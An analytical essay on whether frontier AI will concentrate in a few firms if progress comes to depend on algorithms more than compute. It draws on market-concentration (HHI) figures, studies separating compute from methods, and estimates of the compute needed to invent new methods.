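# Will frontier AI concentrate in a few firms if progress comes to depend on new algorithms?

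## What would a shift from scaling to algorithms change, and who leads now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In late 2026 the developers of such models include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Few companies can pay for the computing power needed to train these models, which is the main reason to expect frontier AI to stay concentrated in a few firms. If the next advances came mainly from better methods, a small firm with a good idea might catch up. But the large firms might find the ideas first, or copy them, and run them on more chips than anyone else has.

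### Compute and algorithms

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, first to make the model better at predicting text (pre-training) and later to make it better at tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning computing work or the chips that do it.

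Around 2020 researchers found that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute, a pattern they call scaling laws. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that scaling laws made very large investments less uncertain, because a firm could estimate beforehand how much a bigger training run would improve its model. Firms invested accordingly. By the figures they cite, the compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year for fifteen years, and spending on it grew about threefold a year.

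Models can also improve through algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute, or reach capabilities that more compute alone would not. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model trained with $100 million of compute gets 20 percent of the questions on a test wrong, and that every tenfold increase in compute cuts errors by a fifth. A $1 billion model then gets 16 percent wrong, and a $10 billion model 12.8 percent. A new method that achieves the same results with a tenth of the compute has a "compute-equivalent gain" of ten. A firm with $100 million can use it to reach 16 percent and match a rival that spends $1 billion without it. Once the rival adopts the method too, its error rate falls to 12.8 percent, again a fifth lower than the smaller firm's. So it matters a lot who finds a method and how long they can keep it to themselves.

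### Three different shifts

People can mean quite different things when they say that progress is moving from scaling to algorithms, and the differences matter for who wins.

One possibility is that compute grows more slowly. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a reason to expect this within a few years. It estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock tripled. If two firms start with a fifth of the total and keep up those rates, they will hold about 80 percent of it within five years, and after that they can grow little faster than the chip industry does. Continuing to quadruple would then require the industry to more than double its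 capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. In the invented example, nobody can afford the $10 billion model, so getting to 12.8 percent takes a better method. But the billion-dollar firm still beats the $100 million firm, and the leaders still hold their chips, so the slowdown gives newcomers little opening.

A second possibility is that compute stays plentiful but each extra unit improves models less. If a tenfold increase now cuts errors by a twentieth instead of a fifth, the $1 billion model gets 19 percent wrong, against 20 percent for the $100 million one, and customers may not notice the difference. The smaller firm has then nearly caught up without inventing anything, and a moderately good new method, kept secret for a while, would put it ahead.

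The most disruptive case is a new method that makes the current one obsolete, so that incumbents' knowledge of the old method, and perhaps some of the hardware they bought for it, loses value. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a partial precedent. Google researchers invented it in 2017, when Google also had plenty of money and large data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook Google, as the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib note in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). But the transformer turned out to reward scale, and the firms that profited from it soon became enormous buyers of compute. A successor might also reward scale, with its own scaling law.

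How far any of these shifts has begun is an empirical question. Each shift's effect on the market would depend on why scale has favoured large firms so far.

### Why scale favours large firms, and why prices fell anyway

In Korinek and Vipra's account, a developer pays a large fixed cost to pre-train a model (about $130 million in compute for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023), a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and then a low cost for each answer. The firm with the most customers therefore has the lowest fixed cost per customer. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can correct prose, plan a holiday and find errors in code, so a firm that has built a model for one market can enter another cheaply. Researchers also like to work where they can train large models, so an entrant often has to pay a premium to hire them away.

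These are the conditions for a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two. Korinek and Vipra add that as frontier models become more expensive to develop, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and they do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than development costs.

Korinek and Vipra worry that in the longer run the market could "tip", as the markets for digital platforms did. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, then a shake-out left one or two with the profits. Scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data and the inertia of users all pushed platforms that way. The comparison only partly fits AI. User inertia carries over, but network effects are weak because one person gains almost nothing when another joins ChatGPT, and user data is not the main source of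 better models. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that platforms lacked, in which a laboratory uses its best model to build the next one faster.

Their other concern is vertical integration. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its own models and puts them into Gmail and its office software. Developers without their own chips depend on cloud companies, some of which sell competing models and can disadvantage a rival or favour their own product. But an integrated firm can also pass on savings, because it takes one profit margin where a chain of firms takes several, so integration is not clearly bad for customers.

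This account was a poor fit for the market its authors observed. In September 2023 they had described a market dominated by one model, GPT-4. By November 2024 sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' preferences, and users would prefer the top model's answer to the runner-up's only about 55 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under twenty months, and many observers thought that leading developers were barely covering the cost of inference. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding.

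Goldstein and Salib think this competition will last. They disagree with legal scholars, chiefly Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who see a natural monopoly forming. They argue from the scaling law that if a somewhat better model needs vastly more compute, a somewhat worse one is vastly cheaper, and falling training costs make it cheaper still. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, although, as they acknowledge, that figure leaves out the research that led up to the run. GPT-4 had cost about $100 million, and V3 was well ahead of it. Goldstein and Salib also argue that a large store of user data is less of an advantage now that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Finally, they argue that fixed costs are not prohibitive given the size of the market, since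 a training run costs perhaps $1 billion and they expected OpenAI to take in $13 billion or more during 2025.

That last comparison makes entry look too easy, because a frontier developer has to keep paying for new models and for the research and trial runs in between. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute frontier companies' losses to this kind of spending, and they accept that competing at the very front is enormously expensive. Their argument is persuasive about models six months behind the best, but much less so about the best models.

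A shift to algorithms would not abolish fixed costs either, because research is itself a fixed cost. A firm pays once to find a method and can then use it in every model, for every customer. However, money would turn into capability less reliably. A firm can use a scaling law to estimate what another billion dollars of training will yield, but nobody has a comparable formula for research spending.

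### The market in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead in revenue. Anthropic reported sales at an annual rate of $81 billion in a November filing, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). In *AI* (2026), the technology commentator Michael Parekh puts OpenAI at about $70 billion and calls the frontier a two-horse race. Anthropic's quarterly sales first passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time*, 2026). Parekh's description understates Google's position, since Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, more than any other firm. Meta is spending heavily to catch up, and DeepSeek and Alibaba lead a group of Chinese developers that release their models for anyone to download.

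Money and chips got xAI near the frontier very quickly, but they did not get it many paying customers, so its fast entry should not be given too much weight. Its chatbot Grok had 1.4 percent of model revenue in early 2026. By May the company had agreed to rent Anthropic its whole first data centre, equivalent to some 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though it was still expanding its second.

Economists usually summarise such a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each firm's percentage share, square it and add up the squares:

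HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 29, 20 and 13 percent of cloud spending, or 63 percent combined before rounding, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The squares of their shares sum to 1,410, and the many small firms add little. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that the three had 67 percent by the second quarter of 2026. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. From 2010 to 2023 the threshold was 2,500, so older and newer studies can label the same score differently.

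Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to each layer of the AI supply chain and finds the model layer the least concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, the largest provider handled 19 percent of usage in July 2026, and the index was 1,149. An index of the organisations that produce frontier models was about 490 for 2025. The index is far higher upstream, at 8,100 for the advanced packaging of AI chips and close to 10,000 for the most advanced chip-printing machines, which one Dutch company makes. Akimitsu concludes that people debating concentration have focused on the wrong layer.

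He is right about the chips, but his figures for models are weak evidence about the frontier. The index of 490 is based on a count of model releases, 164 of them in 2025, so a laboratory that releases ten decent models counts for ten times as much as one that releases a single model better than all of them. The OpenRouter index covers only one platform and leaves out customers who buy directly from a developer, a weakness Akimitsu partly concedes. It also counts tokens, the fragments of text that models process, regardless of their price. Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity. On a similar platform run by Vercel, DeepSeek rose to second place by volume in July while Anthropic took the most revenue, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*.

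Revenue is distributed differently. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* puts Anthropic's share of model revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at 31.4 percent, OpenAI's at 29.0 percent, Google's at 12.1 percent, Microsoft's at 7.2 percent and DeepSeek's at 0.2 percent. Adding the squares of all the shares it lists gives an index of about 2,075, above the 1,800 threshold.

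| What the index counts | Period | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released (Akimitsu) | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud spending (Synergy Research Group) | Q3 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Model revenue (from Counterpoint Research's shares) | Q1 2026 | about 2,075 | 5 |

It is less clear whether concentration is rising or falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices and competition among model providers, reports that the concentration index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. The leading firms may have begun gaining share again since then. Anthropic and OpenAI take about 89 percent of AI start-up revenue, 4.5 percentage points more than six months earlier, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI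 Revenue*. That figure excludes Google, however, and both companies pass part of their revenue to cloud partners.

From here on, market concentration means the HHI of revenue shares, compared with the 1,800 threshold. Revenue is a poor guide to who has the best model, since firms also earn money from older and cheaper models and a laboratory may hold back its strongest one. Concentration at the frontier therefore also needs a cruder measure: how many firms can train a model as good as the best one, and how many months behind the others are.

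## Is frontier progress already coming less from scale?

Developers have used more compute and better methods at the same time, so the rising scores of the best models don't show how much each contributed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two by comparing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They conclude that compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models, and that better methods matter more for small, cheap ones.

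### Separating compute from methods

For each model they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute by multiplying the number of adjustable numbers in the model by the number of tokens in its training text, and then by six. Then they fitted an equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

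Here y is the score, so y / (1 − y) is the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). The period term captures methods that spread through the whole industry. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce". The residual is whatever remains, including luck and any fine-tuning specific to one model.

Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The other terms can then be converted into compute. A model from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had twice the odds of an equally large model from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Doubling the odds through compute alone would take 7.5 times as much, so the shared methods had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.5.

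The differences between developers are larger. By the same conversion, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. But Microsoft's small models were trained partly on text generated by larger models, and the equation leaves out the compute spent on those larger models. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times, with standard errors almost as large as the estimated effects. So the data do not show whether frontier firms had better methods than small developers.

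Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this gap is probably noise or specialisation, but it also suggests that developers cannot reliably predict which of their own models will turn out well.

### How much did compute contribute at the top?

Meta's Llama 2 70B scored highest in the first period, with 30.2 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored highest in the last, with 84.6 percent. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute, and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. These percentages are hard to interpret because the equation uses the logarithm of compute, which has no natural zero, but the change between the two models does not have this problem.

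Llama 2 70B scored 30 percent and GPT-4.5 scored 85 percent, so the odds of a right answer rose about 13-fold. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold, which by the equation should have raised the odds 18-fold, more than the whole improvement. Shared methods should have doubled the odds again, and OpenAI's estimated advantage over Meta should have added another third, for a total predicted rise of 48-fold. The actual rise was smaller mainly because Llama 2 70B scored well above the 15 percent or so that the equation gives for it. GPT-4.5 also scored somewhat below its prediction of about 90 percent.

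GPT-4.5's shortfall could mean that returns to scale diminish for very large models. The paper's appendix offers some support for this. When the researchers split 122 models from major developers into two halves by size, ten times as much compute tripled the odds among the smaller models but multiplied them by only 1.6 among the larger ones.

Bad data could produce the same pattern. Companies rarely publish the size of their largest models, so the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Random errors in measured compute make its effect look weaker than it is. The researchers put GPT-4.5's training at about 4×10²⁷ arithmetic operations, eight times the roughly 5×10²⁶ used for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run.

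Both problems can be put into the calculation. The figures below are rough, since different data would also change the rest of the regression.

| Assumption | Rise in the odds due to compute (actual rise: 13-fold) |
|---|---|
| As in Mertens and colleagues | 18-fold |
| GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4 | 9-fold |
| Compute has the weaker effect found among larger models | 6-fold |
| Both changes | 4-fold |

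Compute accounts for about half of the improvement on the last line, in the sense that it raised the odds nearly fourfold and everything else raised them a little over threefold.

The starting point is a bigger problem. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the data for its period, but it was not the best in the world, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimate, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, that comes to about 13-fold. Most of the 5,000-fold increase is therefore the gap between a mid-sized model that anyone could download and the largest model of its day. Next to a 13-fold increase in compute, a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is almost as important. (That gain is an average over mostly small models, so it may not hold at the frontier.)

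The finding that holds up best is that, among the models that existed in a given period, those with the most compute generally did best, even though efficiency varied a lot. Mertens and colleagues infer that a firm is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute than its rivals, which seems right for the years they studied. New methods could still have produced much of the progress, provided that the leaders used them too.

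Their main conclusion did not change when they left out every model whose size figure came from LifeArchitect.ai. It also held when they used a test of difficult mathematics, although compute's share of the top score fell from 75 to 73 percent and the gain from shared methods rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold.

### Small models improved differently

Below the frontier, methods mattered more. In early 2023 the smallest model from a major developer to score above 15 percent was Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with a fiftieth of the compute. If small developers are included, the reduction in compute is about 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute the fiftyfold reduction about equally to shared methods and to the developers' own techniques.

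However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining what remained to imitate the original. The fiftyfold figure includes the retraining but not the training of the original. Only a firm that already had access to a suitable large model could have made Minitron with so little training.

This benefits customers who want last year's capabilities at a lower price. It is much weaker evidence that a small firm could overtake the leaders, because a 15 percent score on MMLU-Pro was already unremarkable at the start of the period.

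The equation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size. Some methods save a larger proportion in larger runs, and then it makes little sense to attribute separate shares of progress to the method and the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress by finding models that match earlier ones with less compute, had too few suitable models to test whether savings depend on the size of the run.

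### Reasoning models

The most serious limitation is that the data end just as developers were changing how they trained their best models. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute the models used while answering. When they included the ten, training compute accounted for less of frontier progress but was still the largest factor. The exclusion matters more now because most frontier models are reasoning models.

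Frontier progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and the best score on it rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, an evaluation group, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and progress on that measure accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

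If training compute kept growing at about its usual rate, something else must have caused the acceleration, and a better training method is the obvious candidate. This is the best evidence that algorithmic progress has become more important at the frontier since the period Mertens and colleagues studied, although the timing does not prove that a better method caused the acceleration.

Compute was no less useful after developers found this better method, which gave them two new ways to use their chips. In reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps on one problem and get a single grade at the end, so training can use a lot of compute for a little learning. Running the finished model also takes more compute because it writes so much before answering. In an independent test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 62,000 tokens per task,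 while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the same score with 27,000.

### An "age of research"?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field had returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". He called 2012 to 2020 an earlier age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling.

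Like Korinek and Vipra, Sutskever thinks scaling up pre-training was a low-risk investment for companies. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Companies have moved on to scaling reinforcement learning, and he has seen reports that they now use more compute for it than for pre-training. He hesitates to call this scaling, because he thinks the useful question is whether companies could use the same compute more productively.

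His example is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without finishing the game. Similarly, a model with a good value function could learn from a bad approach after a thousand steps instead of only after the final grade. Sutskever says this would only make learning faster, since developers could get the same results without it. He thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without having every attempt graded, and Sutskever believes some undiscovered principle of learning explains the difference.

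Researchers who work on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, also doubt that larger language models are enough. The best known is Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that develops such models. He has argued for years that predicting text will not give a machine the understanding of the physical world that people and animals have.

These arguments concern what current methods will fail to do, so past benchmark scores cannot refute them. The claim that further scaling would not transform the models is easier to check, and evidence from the year since the interview counts against it. When Google released Argon, it scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Google's previous best model outside its cheaper Flash range, released only about seven months earlier, scored 30. Argon belongs to the same broad family of methods, and Google says that compute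 was an important reason for its improvement.

### Google's explanation

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although Argon scored above the trend on an internal capabilities index. The company attributed that score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

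That is direct testimony against the idea that scale has stopped producing gains. But "organisational investment" could include hiring better researchers or giving them more time to improve methods, and without a breakdown nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from compute. The company's account has also shifted. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later named AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the recent gains.

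Both sides have something to gain from their explanations. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, so it benefits if investors think compute determines which companies lead. Sutskever's company had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so it benefits if investors think ideas do.

Google's spending is therefore better evidence than its explanation. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said after Argon's release that the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that Google DeepMind could have the chips, according to 龙's Chinese-language account, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*. Google would be unlikely to do this if it thought extra compute barely improved its models. Pichai also said some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient algorithms, such as ones that need less memory. So Google appears to expect gains from both more compute and better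 algorithms.

### Which shift has begun?

Fairly good evidence suggests that compute is growing more slowly than it did, at least across the whole industry. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October 2026. But 2023 was unusual because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

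Raw computing power also understates what the new chips can do. In the year Epoch AI measured, capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth in agent capacity matters for reinforcement learning as well as serving customers, because a model has to attempt many long tasks to learn from them.

The slowdown has not yet reached the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold a year. But the leaders can grow this much faster than the chip industry for only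 a few years.

Evidence is mixed on whether each extra unit of compute now improves models less. Compute has a weaker effect among larger models, and the supply of text for pre-training is limited, which both suggest that it does. But reinforcement learning gave developers another productive use for compute, and progress accelerated after they adopted it. Returns to compute may well be diminishing for pre-training while remaining high for training as a whole.

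There is no sign yet in frontier models of a new method that makes the present one obsolete. Reasoning models came closest, but developers built them on pre-trained language models, so the incumbents kept the value of their earlier work and needed even more chips. Algorithmic progress has probably contributed almost as much to the frontier as compute has, and perhaps more since 2024, but it has not made compute any less of an advantage.

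## Can a firm with little compute invent frontier algorithms?

The leading developers have had both the most compute and good methods, so it is unclear whether they needed the compute to find the methods. A small firm can probably afford to invent an important new method, but it will find it harder to check that the method works in very large models, and it may gain less from using it than a richer rival would.

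### Gains that grow with compute

Some methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. The new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match a model trained with the old method and compute C.

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The avoidable part usually falls as a power of compute:

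old method: loss = A × C^(−a)

new method: loss = B × C^(−b)

The larger the exponent, the faster the loss falls as compute grows. To find f(C), set the old method's loss at C equal to the new method's loss at C/f(C), and solve:

A × C^(−a) = B × (C/f(C))^(−b)

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows as C to the power 1 − a/b.

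Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before the transformer, and 0.093 for the transformer. With these values as a and b, 1 − a/b is about 0.28, so the transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose a poor firm has $100 million for training and a rich one has $1 billion. Somebody then finds a method that improves on the present one as the transformer improved on the LSTM, and it would let the poor firm reproduce its existing model for $10 million, a tenfold gain. The rest follows from the formula.

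| | Poor firm | Rich firm |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Gain at the scale of its existing model | 10 | 19 |
| Cost of matching that model with the new method | $10 million | $53 million |
| What its new model would have cost with the old method | $2.4 billion | $60 billion |

If only the poor firm has the method, it wins, because its new model is as good as one that would previously have cost $2.4 billion. It would still lose to a rival with $10 billion. But once both firms have the method, the rich firm's advantage grows from tenfold to 24-fold, measured by what their models would have cost under the old method. The difference in quality grows less, since ten times the compute used to cut the avoidable loss by 14 percent and now cuts it by 19 percent.

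### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and others that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, removing or replacing one component of a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The model had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

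The gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components of a modern transformer to their older forms at the same time, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate tests implied 3.55 times. Everything they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a total gain of 7.9 times, far short of 22,000.

The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, while a transformer compares all the tokens with one another at once. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. By contrast, the older and newer transformers improved with scale at almost the same rate.

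A second gain that depended on scale came from better advice about how to divide compute between model size and training text. The scaling laws that Kaplan and others published in 2020 led developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and others found, in work known as Chinchilla, that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. This correction matters more in larger training runs.

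Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 levels of compute, the transformer produced a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted a 2.6-fold gain. Allowing for rounding, these multiply to a total of 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 percent of that total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. A developer using only 10¹⁶ operations would have seen a total gain of about 20-fold. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from the transformer alone, as its benefits grew with the number of chips firms bought.

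These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The models in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The researchers extended the results to 1.3×10²² operations, more than ten thousand times the compute of their largest runs. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction changes the total to between 485 and 35,860, although the same two changes still account for most of it. The researchers concede that few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, adds that the scale dependence could itself change with scale.

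The paper may also understate the importance of scale. It counts a fixed twofold gain for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model processes each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that put this gain at sevenfold and twentyfold in larger runs, and in both it keeps growing with compute. I would not put much weight on the exact multiples, but the most valuable methods have probably favoured the firms with the most compute.

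Better training data might be an exception. In an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and Han combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold from better designs. The oldest design was already a transformer, so the gain from better designs fits with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found from changes made after the transformer.

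A firm with little compute can test ways of selecting training text, but Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text too. They also think that compute savings understate the value of better designs, because many of those designs stopped large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Such designs are worth most to a firm that can afford large runs.

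### Having the idea

A method that favours rich firms can be invented elsewhere. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half could have been developed on eight H100 chips.

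The transformer, the most valuable invention in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, was among those that took the least compute to develop. "Attention Is All You Need" came from Google, but the work used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

The costs in the table below are rough. They are based on two assumptions from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026): a recent Nvidia chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, and it runs at 15 to 35 percent of its top speed during pre-training.

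| Innovation | Year | Operations (Barnett) | Approximate cost at recent prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4×10¹⁹ | $50 to $220 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's main calculation | 2022 | 6×10²⁰ | $700 to $3,500 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1×10²³ | $130,000 to $590,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 4×10²³ | $460,000 to $2.2 million |

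Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Chips became cheaper much more slowly, so costs rose quickly. Of the eight innovations in the catalogue that date from 2024, seven used more than 6×10²² operations, at least 1,500 times as many as the transformer. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, which would cost a few million dollars at the same prices.

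Other innovations take hardly any computation to develop but require a lot of hardware. They make up a quarter of the catalogue, and most are ways to split a training run across many chips or do the same mathematics more efficiently. The researchers did not have to train a whole model, because they knew their methods would not change the result, but one team used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. A small firm could rent that many for a short test, but it would have little reason to work on the problem unless it expected to train on large clusters.

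Barnett counts only the experiments that the papers report. He leaves out failed attempts, earlier research that each innovation built on, and later work to confirm it in larger models. He also could not include the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Failures alone might make the true cost several times higher than his estimate. Even if the cost were $20 million, a well-funded start-up could afford it, and it would be far less than the cost of a frontier model.

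Universities produced only seven of the 36 innovations, including FlashAttention, and companies produced the rest. This split may reflect where the researchers work more than what the experiments cost. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the richest laboratories can pay the most for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

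A shortage of compute does give researchers a strong reason to look for savings. A laboratory with a small budget may take a chance on an unusual design because it has less to lose if the design fails than one planning an enormous training run. DeepSeek, with much less compute than the American leaders, developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for its V3 model, though this may overstate its contribution because developers tend to cite their own work. But scarcity can also steer researchers towards methods that mainly help small models, as Barnett notes, and those would not take a firm to the frontier.

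### Proving that it works at scale

A small experiment can mislead researchers about how an algorithm will perform in a large model. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models a lot but do little for small ones or even harm them. They class the transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent.

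Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods on two sizes of a small language model. Three compute-independent methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and, in the larger one, did about as well as the methods they replaced. That trend is consistent with large gains at the frontier, but the experiment showed no such gains at the scales it tested. The evidence for large gains comes from earlier papers, including the original transformer experiments, from which Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20× to 50×.

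"Compute-dependent" therefore means something stricter here than it would for Gundlach and colleagues, who found the transformer well ahead of the LSTM even in their smallest comparison. The difference matters a lot to a firm with little compute. If a method helps a little in small models and much more in large ones, small experiments will give the firm a reason to continue, but if the method helps only above some threshold, the firm may discard it.

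*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a transformer needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it did not look important. It became valuable once models had grown.

The opposite mistake, trusting a method that works only at small scale, may be just as common. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute it was best to filter nothing.

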